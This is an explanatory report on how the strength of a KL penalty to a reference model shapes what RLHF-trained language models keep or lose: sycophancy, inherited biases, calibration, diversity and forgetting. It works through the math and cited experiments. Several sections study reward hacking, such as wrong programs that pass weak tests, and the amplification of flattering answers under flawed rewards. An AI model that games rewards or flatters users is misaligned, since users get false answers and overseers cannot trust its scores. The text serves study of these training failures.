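# How the strength of a KL anchor to a base model affects corrigibility, capability and inherited flaws

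## The KL anchor and what its strength controls

A large language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers train the model in stages. The longest stage, pretraining, fits it to a very large collection of documents and produces the base model, which continues text but does little else reliably. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?". A base model may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, while a model with further training answers "Paris".

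Post-training covers all training after pretraining. Lambert divides it into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning moves the model towards answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program such as a unit test or an answer check grades the model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers, each answer receives a numerical grade called a reward, and each update makes the high-reward answers more probable. When no program can grade the answers, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons between answers.

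A reward captures only part of what its designers want, and a model trained only to maximize it can lose fluency, variety and knowledge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on human comparisons and subtracted from the reward a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. They used the penalty to keep the output varied, to keep it within the range where the reward model's scores are still valid, and to keep it coherent and on topic, which mattered because they had asked their raters only about style. The penalty is a KL anchor, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the distance from the frozen pretrained model, called the reference model. The penalty's weight, β, is the anchor strength. The larger β is, the more the trained model keeps of the reference model's strengths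 and faults, and the less the reward can change them.

### Measuring the distance

Fix a prompt. Write q(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to an answer y, and p(y) for the probability under the model in training. The KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ),

with the sum running over all possible answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models agree on every answer and positive otherwise. It is an average, over the answers that the trained model now gives, of how much more probable training has made them: if every answer the model still gives has become twice as probable as before, the KL is log 2, about 0.69 nats.

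Lambert notes in *Regularization* that "KL distance" is a colloquialism, since the quantity lacks the formal properties of a distance. In particular, it changes when p and q trade places. The order above, known as reverse KL, heavily penalizes placing probability where the reference model has little, and the penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model rules out. It penalizes dropping behaviours only lightly. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1% of the reference model's answers. Removing it, while keeping the proportions of the rest the same, gives a KL of −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Making it universal gives log 100, or about 4.6 nats. So the penalty guards much better against new behaviours than against the loss of rare ones.

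The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The KL for the whole answer is also a sum over tokens (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*). There are too many possible answers to add up, so training code samples some from the current model and compares the log-probabilities that the current and base models give to the sampled tokens. In practice, the whole-answer figure is much larger than the per-token figure. For example, 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over an answer of 500 tokens.

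### The objective and its exact solution

The standard objective is to choose p so as to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(p ‖ q).

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. For a fixed prompt the problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to p(y), and set the result to zero:

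r(y) − β · ( log( p(y) / q(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Rearranged, log p(y) equals log q(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Exponentiating gives

p(y) = q(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the total of q(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) over all answers and makes the probabilities sum to one. In words: take each answer's probability under the reference model, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and renormalise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show what happens without the penalty. The optimum then puts all probability on the answer with the highest reward, and does so even if the reward is a perfect measure of quality.

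Much of the anchor's behaviour follows from comparing two answers, a and b. Z cancels, and

p(a)/p(b) = ( q(a)/q(b) ) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β ).

If two answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, at every value of β. It therefore preserves the relative probability of flawed and sound answers when the reward does not distinguish between them. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the optimal policy. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

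At β = 0 the objective no longer includes the reference model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the wholesale loss of earlier abilities. If a hundred different answers all pass a unit test, even a tiny β selects the mixture that gives them in the same relative proportions as the reference model. At zero, every mixture of those answers scores equally well, so accidents of training determine which one the model learns.

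All this describes an ideal case in which each answer's probability can move freely. In a real network, answers share weights, so changing the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that the usual algorithms approximate the ideal solution only near the end of training and with a sufficiently flexible model. Their paper multiplies the KL term by 1/β, so a larger β there means a weaker anchor. This report uses β for the weight on the KL penalty, so a larger β means a stronger anchor, and it converts results from the inverse notation to match.

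### A worked example

Suppose a user states a false belief and asks for the model's view. The reference model gives a correct answer with probability 0.30, a flattering wrong answer with probability 0.20 and a useless one with probability 0.50. A flawed reward model scores the correct answer 1.0, the flattering one 1.2 and the useless one 0. At β = 0.5, the multipliers exp(reward/β) are exp(2) = 7.39, exp(2.4) = 11.02 and 1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 2.22, 2.20 and 0.50, and dividing by their sum, 4.92, gives new probabilities of about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

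| Anchor strength | Correct | Flattering | Useless | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (β very large) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| β close to 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 1.61 |

As the anchor weakens, the correct answer's share rises to a peak of about 0.45, near β = 0.48, and then falls. An answer gains share only while its reward is above the current average. The correct answer is above average at first because the useless answer lowers the average. Once the useless answer has nearly gone, the average passes the correct answer's reward of 1.0, and the correct answer starts to lose share. The average reward rises all the way down the table, so anyone who watched only the reward would see steady improvement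 and miss the over-optimisation.

The flattering answer has the highest reward, so its share grows as β falls. No value of β brings that share below the 0.20 it had in the reference model, and the β that produces the most correct answers more than doubles it. Getting it below 0.20 requires changing something other than β. If better raters brought the flattering answer's reward down to 0, then β = 0.5 would give the correct answer a share of 0.76 and the flattering one 0.07.

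The flattering answer is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. The same arithmetic applies to other behaviours, such as refusal, compliance with jailbreaks, and corrigibility. Refusal means declining a request, which is desirable when the request is dangerous and a fault, called over-refusal, when it is harmless. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Corrigibility means accepting correction, retraining and shutdown by the people responsible for the model. For each behaviour, the optimum depends on how often the reference model shows it, how much reward it receives, and β.

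### Other ways to control the distance

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model and no sampling during training, but it has the same β. Rafailov and colleagues solve the closed form for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log( p(y)/q(y) ) + β · log Z. They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference in reward. Z cancels again. What remains is a loss on pairs of answers, one preferred (w) and one rejected (l):

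loss = −log σ( β · log( p(w)/q(w) ) − β · log( p(l)/q(l) ) ),

where σ is the logistic function. Here β sets how far the probabilities must move to express a given preference. A reward gap of 1 between two answers corresponds to a change of 10 in the logarithm of their probability ratio at β = 0.1, and to a change of 100 at β = 0.01.

The useful range of β, the strength of the KL anchor, can be narrow. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) ran DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models, a Mistral model and Tulu 2, using the same preference data and anchoring each to its own supervised fine-tuned version. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction following. The Mistral model started at 7.57 and scored 14.03 at β = 0.1, a best of 16.25 at 0.01, and 12.36 at 0.005. Tulu 2 started at 8.50 and did best at β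 = 0.02, with 10.46, but scored below its starting point at 0.01 and degenerated at 0.005. These are old, small models, but they show that the best β for one model can harm another trained on the same data.

Stopping training early also limits how far a model moves from its starting point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained GPT-3 models with reinforcement learning and measured KL from the supervised fine-tuned version. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Adding a penalty did not measurably change the quality of the answers at a given KL, but training settled at a smaller KL, much as if it had been stopped earlier. They caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings, so it is weak evidence that the penalty is redundant. It does show that any description of an anchor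 should include the length of training as well as β.

Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. With n = 1 the result is the reference model itself, and a larger n moves further from it. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that a particular answer is returned. It is the probability that all n draws score no higher than that answer, minus the probability that they all score strictly lower. For the three answers above, n = 2 gives probabilities of 0.39 for the correct answer, 0.36 for the flattering one and 0.25 for the useless one. With n = 4 they are 0.35, 0.59 and 0.06, and with n = 16 the flattering answer reaches 0.97. As n grows, the correct answer's probability rises and then falls, as it did when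 β varied.

Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n, though many papers report it as the KL itself. The bound is close when each answer is improbable, as with long free text, and loose when a few answers dominate. In the example with n = 16, the true KL is 1.47 nats and the formula gives 1.84, which is more than any distribution over these three answers could reach.

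An adaptive penalty adjusts β to keep the KL near a chosen target. After each update, Ziegler and colleagues raised β if the KL was above the target and lowered it if the KL was below, by at most 2% at a time. Some DPO variants also adjust β. *β-DPO* (2024) changes it during training, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets it separately for each pair of answers.

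Current practice has moved away from such controllers. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes the norm in 2026 as a small fixed β or, in many recipes with verifiable rewards, no KL term. GLM-5's developers removed the term to speed up learning, and Kimi K3's use neither a penalty nor a reference model. TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and it settles on β = 0. Lambert's explanation is that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models, and that in long tasks with many tool calls, a more pressing problem is the mismatch between the model being updated and the slightly older copy that generates the answers. At β = 0, the learning rate and the length of the run determine how far the model moves from its starting point.

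### Why equal β need not mean equal distance

Two experiments that both report β = 0.1 may have anchored their models very differently. The most obvious reason is the scale of the reward, since the solution depends on reward and β only through the ratio reward/β. Doubling the three rewards in the example to 2.0, 2.4 and 0 would give β = 1 the shares and KL now listed for β = 0.5. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a variance of 1 for consistency, but a pass-or-fail reward from a unit test and the raw output of a reward model have no common unit. Even with rescaling, they found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which is why they built their controller.

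The way the KL penalty is coded can also change its effect drastically. Shah and colleagues compared two common estimates of the per-token KL: K1, the log-ratio log(p/q), and K3, q/p − 1 − log(q/p), which varies less from sample to sample. A programmer can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the training loss. Both estimates equal the true KL on average, but only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. With K1 in the loss, the penalty's average gradient is exactly zero, so β = 1 anchors the model no more than β = 0. Shah and colleagues tested the four arrangements by training the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. K1 in the loss made training unstable at several values of β, and K3 in the reward led to collapse. K3 in the loss, which the popular algorithm GRPO uses, trained stably although its gradient is biased. Some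 code also averages the penalty over tokens while other code sums it, which changes the effective strength of the anchor by a factor of 500 for a 500-token answer.

Measured KL is a better basis for comparison than β, but it also has limits. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward, and they advise against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a model increase KL without affecting the reward, while a well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL. Measured KL is also an average over prompts, so it can barely register a large change on rare ones. For example, if one prompt in a thousand concerns shutting the model down, raising the probability of a particular response to that prompt from 1% to 100% adds less than 0.005 nats to the average.

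### Three kinds of reference model

A KL figure can be interpreted only if the reference model is known. The reference may be a raw base model. Ziegler and colleagues anchored to GPT-2, which had no training as an assistant, though for the style tasks they first trained it further on books. Shah and colleagues anchored Qwen2.5-7B to its own pretrained version. Far more often, according to Lambert, the reference is an instruction-tuned model, one that supervised fine-tuning has taught to answer questions. Rafailov, Gao and Liu and their respective colleagues used this kind of reference. The reference may also be a safety-trained model, if someone wants to train it for a further purpose while keeping its learned refusal of dangerous requests.

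These differences are easy to miss because papers use the word "base" for different kinds of model. Rafailov and colleagues use "base reference policy" to mean the model after supervised fine-tuning. Shah and colleagues call the reference the "initial base model" in all their experiments, but one experiment starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is already a chat model. Shapira and colleagues use the subscript "base" for whatever fixed model the penalty refers to.

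The choice of reference model can matter more than β does. Suppose the three answers and their flawed rewards stay the same, but earlier training has produced a reference model that gives the correct answer with probability 0.60, the flattering one with 0.02 and the useless one with 0.38. At β = 0.1, the probability of the flattering answer after training is now 0.20, compared with 0.83 before. At β = 0.05, it rises to 0.65. A better reference model therefore allows a weaker anchor, but if the anchor is weakened too far, the flawed reward still makes the flattering answer likely. The effect of a strong anchor on safety also depends on the reference model. Anchoring to a safety-trained model preserves refusals, while anchoring to a raw base model pulls the trained model towards text in which refusals follow no consistent policy.

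## What an anchored model inherits from its base

If the reward doesn't penalise a flaw in the base model, the flaw remains at the exact optimum, whatever the strength of the KL anchor. Real training only approximates that optimum, so the flaw can end up rarer or more common than it would be at the optimum.

### Equal rewards leave the odds unchanged

At the optimum, the odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β ). If both answers have the same reward, that factor is 1 for any β above zero, so the odds stay the same as the reference model's.

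In the earlier three-answer example, suppose the raters cannot tell the correct answer from the flattering one, so the reward model scores both at 1.0 and the useless answer at 0.

| Anchor strength | Correct | Flattering | Useless | Correct : flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (β very large) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 3 : 2 |
| β = 1 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 3 : 2 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 3 : 2 |
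| β close to 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 3 : 2 |

Training moves the useless answer's probability to the other two answers in proportion to what each already had. The odds between those two stay the same, but the flattering answer still becomes twice as common, so users would see the flaw more often.

Multiplying the odds of one answer over another by k requires a reward gap of β · log k between them. Moving the odds in favour of the correct answer from 3 : 2 to 15 : 1, a factor of 10, takes a gap of 2.3 at β = 1 but only 0.23 at β = 0.1. With a weak anchor, a reward that slightly but accurately favours correct answers can therefore make them much more likely, but slight errors in the reward are magnified just as much.

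The same algebra applies to good answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when every correct solution gets the same reward, lowering β does not make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one. They instead keep β fixed and add reward to good answers that the reference model rarely gives. By the formula above, an answer that is one-thirtieth as likely as another under the reference model needs an extra reward of β · log 30, or about 3.4β, to become equally likely.

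With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimally trained model is a filtered version of the base model, in which passing answers have more total probability but the same relative proportions. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) explicitly target this filtered distribution because they think ordinary reinforcement learning misses it. They say ordinary training concentrates on some correct answers and neglects others, so the model loses variety that the optimum would have kept.

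### What shared weights do to the odds

This invariance of the odds assumes the ideal case, in which answers do not share weights. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measures how far ordinary training departs from that ideal, using a task small enough to compute every answer's probability exactly at every step. A two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters multiplies two digits between 2 and 9, which gives 64 prompts with 100 possible answers each, "00" to "99". The researchers first trained the network from scratch by supervised learning, on targets that included a 3% share of chosen wrong answers. The resulting network is both the starting point and the reference model, and it gives the correct answer with an average probability of 0.441.

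In the reinforcement learning stage, a program rewards the correct answer and, by design, one wrong answer per prompt. The hack fraction is the share of a prompt's rewarded probability that lies on the wrong answer, averaged over prompts. It starts at 0.128 and, at the exact optimum, remains at that value for every β. If we instead pool the rewarded answers from all prompts, the wrong share rises by 0.057 even when each prompt's odds stay fixed, because filtering adds rewarded answers mostly on hard prompts, where a larger share of them are wrong.

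Li and colleagues varied what they call universality, the fraction of prompts on which the program accepts the same wrong answer. At a universality of 1/64, the program accepts a different wrong answer on each prompt, while at 1 it accepts the same one, such as "97", on every prompt. In both cases it accepts exactly one wrong answer per prompt, so counting its errors would not reveal the difference.

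Universality matters because all prompts use the same weights. Under gradient training, the log-probability of answer y to prompt x changes at the rate

d/dt log p(y | x) = average over prompts x′ of Cov( r(x′, y′), K ),

where y′ ranges over the model's answers to x′, and K is the inner product of the gradients of log p(y | x) and log p(y′ | x′). K measures how much an update that raises one of these log-probabilities also raises the other. If each prompt had its own weights, K would be zero between different prompts. With shared weights, every prompt that accepts "97" raises its probability elsewhere too, and every prompt that rejects it lowers it elsewhere, since training pushes down any answer that scores below the prompt's average. A wrong answer that only one prompt accepts gains there and loses on the other 63.

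Li and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, sharing favours a wrong answer when the prompts that accept it hold a share of the model's probability for it, weighted by K, that exceeds the model's current pass rate. This threshold rises with the pass rate during training, so the same wrong answer can gain at first and lose later. The threshold leaves out a part of the drift about as large as the part it describes. It gave the right sign for 93% of averages over prompts but for only 70% of individual prompts.

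They then trained without a KL penalty, using ten random seeds per setting:

| Training method | Change in hack fraction, universality 1/64 | Change in hack fraction, universality 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate chosen by final reward | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −0.103 | +0.663 |

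In the first row, training nearly eliminated the scattered errors, cutting the hack fraction to 0.025 with a true accuracy of 0.974. With the universal error, accuracy was 0.840. The +0.028 change is smaller than its standard error of 0.050, and the median run finished slightly below the base level, so this row is not enough to establish amplification, though the other rows are. In those rows, a large enough learning rate amplified even the scattered errors. Hacking ended higher at high universality than at low at every learning rate where training converged.

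To confirm that shared weights were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer. The dependence on universality disappeared, and the copies kept an accuracy of 0.959 with the universal error. Separate weights do not restore the invariance exactly, because under plain gradient ascent the more probable of two equally rewarded answers gains on the other. In the example above, the 3:2 odds would drift towards the correct answer, but if the reference model flattered more often than it told the truth, they would drift towards flattery.

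Adding the KL penalty pulled the model back towards the exact result. At universality 1/64, raising β to 0.3 changed the drift from −0.104 to 0.000, so the hack fraction returned to its base level, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. Most of that loss comes from the hack fraction, because if about 13% of the rewarded probability on an average prompt lies on a wrong answer, accuracy cannot exceed about 0.87. The rest arises because the penalty keeps some probability on unrewarded answers. Here the anchor kept a flaw that unanchored training would have removed. Where training amplifies a flaw, the same pull should help, and Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty is useful only when the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach.

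Repairing the reward can matter more. Li and colleagues started from a model with both a universal error and scattered ones, and compared two repairs to the program, each removing the same number of accepted wrong answers. Removing the universal error gave an accuracy of 0.987, and removing the scattered ones gave 0.909. At the higher learning rate of 0.003, the gap grew from 8 points to 38.

These results come from a very small model with two-digit answers. The researchers planted the errors during supervised training, whereas a language model would have to find them. A shared error here is also one identical string, but in a language model the same kind of error might appear in answers that look nothing alike. The experiment shows that shared weights can push a flaw in either direction, but it is little help in predicting which direction to expect in a large model.

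Some evidence from real language models favours plain inheritance, even with no anchor. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three instruction-tuned models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters at β = 0 on 250 short Python tasks, each with about three tests that some wrong programs passed. Zhang also sampled programs from the models before reinforcement learning and kept those that passed these weak tests but failed a stricter set. On 9 of 11 recurring errors, these programs gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' programs did. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong did not grow over 400 training steps. It also did not grow when two of the models were run for 800 steps, although the test on one of them could have missed a modest rise. A wrong program that passes the tests receives the same reward as a correct one, so when both appear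 in the same group of samples, the reward gives the update no basis for favouring either.

Training did not suppress these errors, although the toy model might suggest that it would, since they were specific to particular tasks. Li and colleagues propose measuring where the models' probability for these errors lies, but nobody has done this yet. For now, Zhang's result shows that removing the anchor does not necessarily rid a model of the errors it started with, at least in small models and short runs.

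### What base models bring

Much of what a base model brings is worth keeping, most obviously its knowledge. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) cites earlier findings that pretrained models already have most of their eventual capabilities and that fine-tuning mainly enhances them.

Base models also tend to be well calibrated: their confidence matches how often they are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned versions were not, and base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned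 step by step. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is because pretraining penalises miscalibration. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering the probability of those answers would reduce its training loss, and long pretraining should find such an easy improvement. Reinforcement learning rewards the best-scoring answer and does not penalise miscalibration in this way. A KL anchor could therefore preserve the base model's calibration, but the study did not vary β, so it did not measure how much calibration an anchor of a given strength preserves.

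Another strength an anchored model can inherit is variety in its answers. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) is one of a growing number of papers on the diversity that models lose in post-training. Anchoring to a raw base model protects this diversity, but anchoring to an instruction-tuned model can protect only what remains after supervised fine-tuning.

The same pretraining text contains people's prejudices and errors of judgement. Itzhak and colleagues tested 32 such biases, including stereotyping, favouring one's own group, and framing, in which a "90% survival rate" sounds better than a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, with three random seeds. Models that shared a pretrained origin had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data.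 Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by other developers supported the same conclusion.

Models can be biased towards judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the two pretrained models scored close to zero for this bias, 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5, on a scale from −1 to 1. After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Pretraining seems mainly to have shaped how each model responded to fine-tuning, rather than supplying a visible bias for fine-tuning to preserve. Testing a base model for a flaw may therefore understate the flaw in models fine-tuned from it. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning with no KL penalty, so these biases can persist without an anchor. Other inherited flaws include some sycophancy and harmful answers that can still be elicited after safety training.

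### Minority preferences

On a matter of taste, a developer may want the model's answers to reflect how opinion divides. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that a KL anchor generally prevents this, even with a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is then log(7/3), and the optimal policy has odds of

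( q(A)/q(B) ) · (7/3)^(1/β).

The table gives the share of A after training, for three reference models that differ only in how often they chose A over B at the start.

| Reference model's share for A | β = 1 | β = 0.28 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 70% | 95% | over 99% |
| 10% | 21% | 70% | over 99% |

A strong anchor carries over the reference model's leaning, and in the bottom row at β = 1 it turns a 70% majority into a 21% minority. A weak anchor exaggerates the majority. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes this effect as raising the population's preferences to the power 1/β, which is the tenth power at β = 0.1 and the hundredth at β = 0.01. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) finds that, in the limit, a fully optimised model tends to give a single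 response, even when no response would win a majority against each of the others. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of minority views preference collapse. A value of β that gives the right split for one question will usually give the wrong split for another, because the reference model's leaning differs between questions. Replacing KL with another f-divergence does not help.

Their alternative drops the reference model and rewards the policy for spreading its probability across answers. The optimal policy then matches human preferences exactly, but a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned this way sometimes repeated the word "thank" indefinitely. A second version restores the reference model but applies the usual KL penalty only to answers whose probability under that model is below a threshold. For answers at or above the threshold, their relative probabilities under the reference model don't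 affect training. The reference model thus helps keep the text natural without determining which reasonable answer is more common.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, with a supervised fine-tuned version as the reference. They measured the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's over pairs of sampled answers. At β = 1, the new method reduced the mismatch from 2.23 under the standard penalty to 1.57, but perplexity worsened from 4.82 to 5.64. The reference model assigns a much higher probability to one of almost any two answers, and Xiao and colleagues suspect this is mainly because an answer's probability shrinks with every added token. Some of the measured mismatch may therefore reflect length more than opinion. Matching the population is also the wrong goal for questions of fact, since a model should not give a wrong answer 30% of the time because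 30% of people believe it.

### Biases in the reward model's own base

So far the reward has been independent of any base model, but developers usually build a reward model by further training a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". On average, five of the ten top-scoring tokens for the Gemma group concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. Even when one developer trained two reward models on the same preference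 data, the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest.

The same split appears in the probabilities of both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained models, which suggests it comes from pretraining. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped closing. Training on roughly 100,000 pairs or more largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Other researchers trained a separate pair of reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, and a large gap remained. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. This term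 may have preserved the base model's values too, but no experiment isolated its effect.

These are one-word answers, and a difference between two families does not show which of them is wrong. The experiments also measured reward scores, so the effect on a model trained against those scores is inferred from the formula for the optimum. In that formula, the reference model's bias and the reward model's bias multiply. Suppose a reference model gives "Freedom" twice as often as "Love", and a reward model from the same family scores "Freedom" 0.2 higher. The trained model then gives "Freedom" about 2.4 times as often at β = 1 and about 15 times as often at β = 0.1. Weakening the anchor does not change the reference model's factor of 2, but it increases the reward model's factor.

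## Knowledge and capability kept or lost as the model moves away

Training a model on one task can lower its scores on others, because the tasks share weights and the new reward does not correct the side effects. A KL anchor might limit these drops, depending on which prompts the penalty covers.

### Which prompts the penalty covers

The usual penalty compares the trained model with the reference model only on the training prompts. If those are all mathematics problems, the model can stay close to the reference on mathematics while its translations get worse, and the penalty will not reflect the change.

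Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that shows which KL matters. Suppose a model has learned an old task and now trains on a new one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward on the old task can change by at most

√( KL(old ‖ new) / 2 ),

where the KL is for whole answers, averaged over the old task's prompts. A KL of 0.02 nats limits the fall in accuracy to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and rules nothing out. KL on the new task's prompts does not appear in the bound, so keeping it small protects the old task only if the two sets of prompts are similar, or if the shared weights happen to tie the model's behaviour on them together.

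The bound also uses forward KL, in which the earlier model comes first. Forward KL averages over the earlier model's answers, so it grows large when the trained model stops giving one of them. Completely removing a rare behaviour adds little to reverse KL, the usual penalty, but makes forward KL infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) tracks both during reinforcement learning and reports that raising β shrinks reverse KL drastically, while forward KL falls much more slowly. Reverse KL can therefore be low under a strong anchor even when the model has stopped giving many of its earlier answers.

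### KL on the new task as a predictor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that forward KL from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets on other tasks. This would be useful because nobody can list all of a language model's earlier abilities, let alone measure KL on each.

"RL's Razor" compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training dozens of models under varied settings and testing them on unrelated tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, was trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, was trained to pick up a can. As accuracy on the new task rose, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier performance, while the supervised models lost a good deal of theirs, most of all after training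 on mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so an anchor cannot explain the difference.

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test, ParityMNIST. A three-layer network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, every even digit is correct. They first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, where the task is to classify pictures of clothing by type. Then they fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

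The parity task has many perfect solutions at different distances from the starting network. The first stage of training gave each image a random label of the right parity, so suppose the starting network gives each of the five even digits equal probability when shown an even digit. Always answering 0 for these images requires a reverse KL of log 5, or 1.6 nats. Splitting the answers equally between 0 and 4 requires log 2.5, or 0.9 nats, and keeping the original probabilities requires none.

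When forgetting was plotted against KL, the results from both training methods lay on the same curve. A quadratic fit on forward KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, and one on reverse KL explained 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, the fit on forward KL explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated, for each image, the distribution over correct labels closest to the starting network's predictions. Supervised training on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is better evidence than the curve because the distance changes while the training method stays supervised. Another supervised network, trained on the outputs of a network that had gone through reinforcement learning, matched that network on both tasks.

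They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy training, meaning training on answers sampled from the current model. It can only reinforce answers the model already gives, which favours nearby solutions. They prove that, under idealised conditions that real networks do not meet exactly, training on a pass-or-fail reward converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting point. Supervised fine-tuning has no such restraint because, as *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) points out in a study of robot models, it raises the probability of each example action however improbable that action was under the starting model.

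### Weaker correlations in language models

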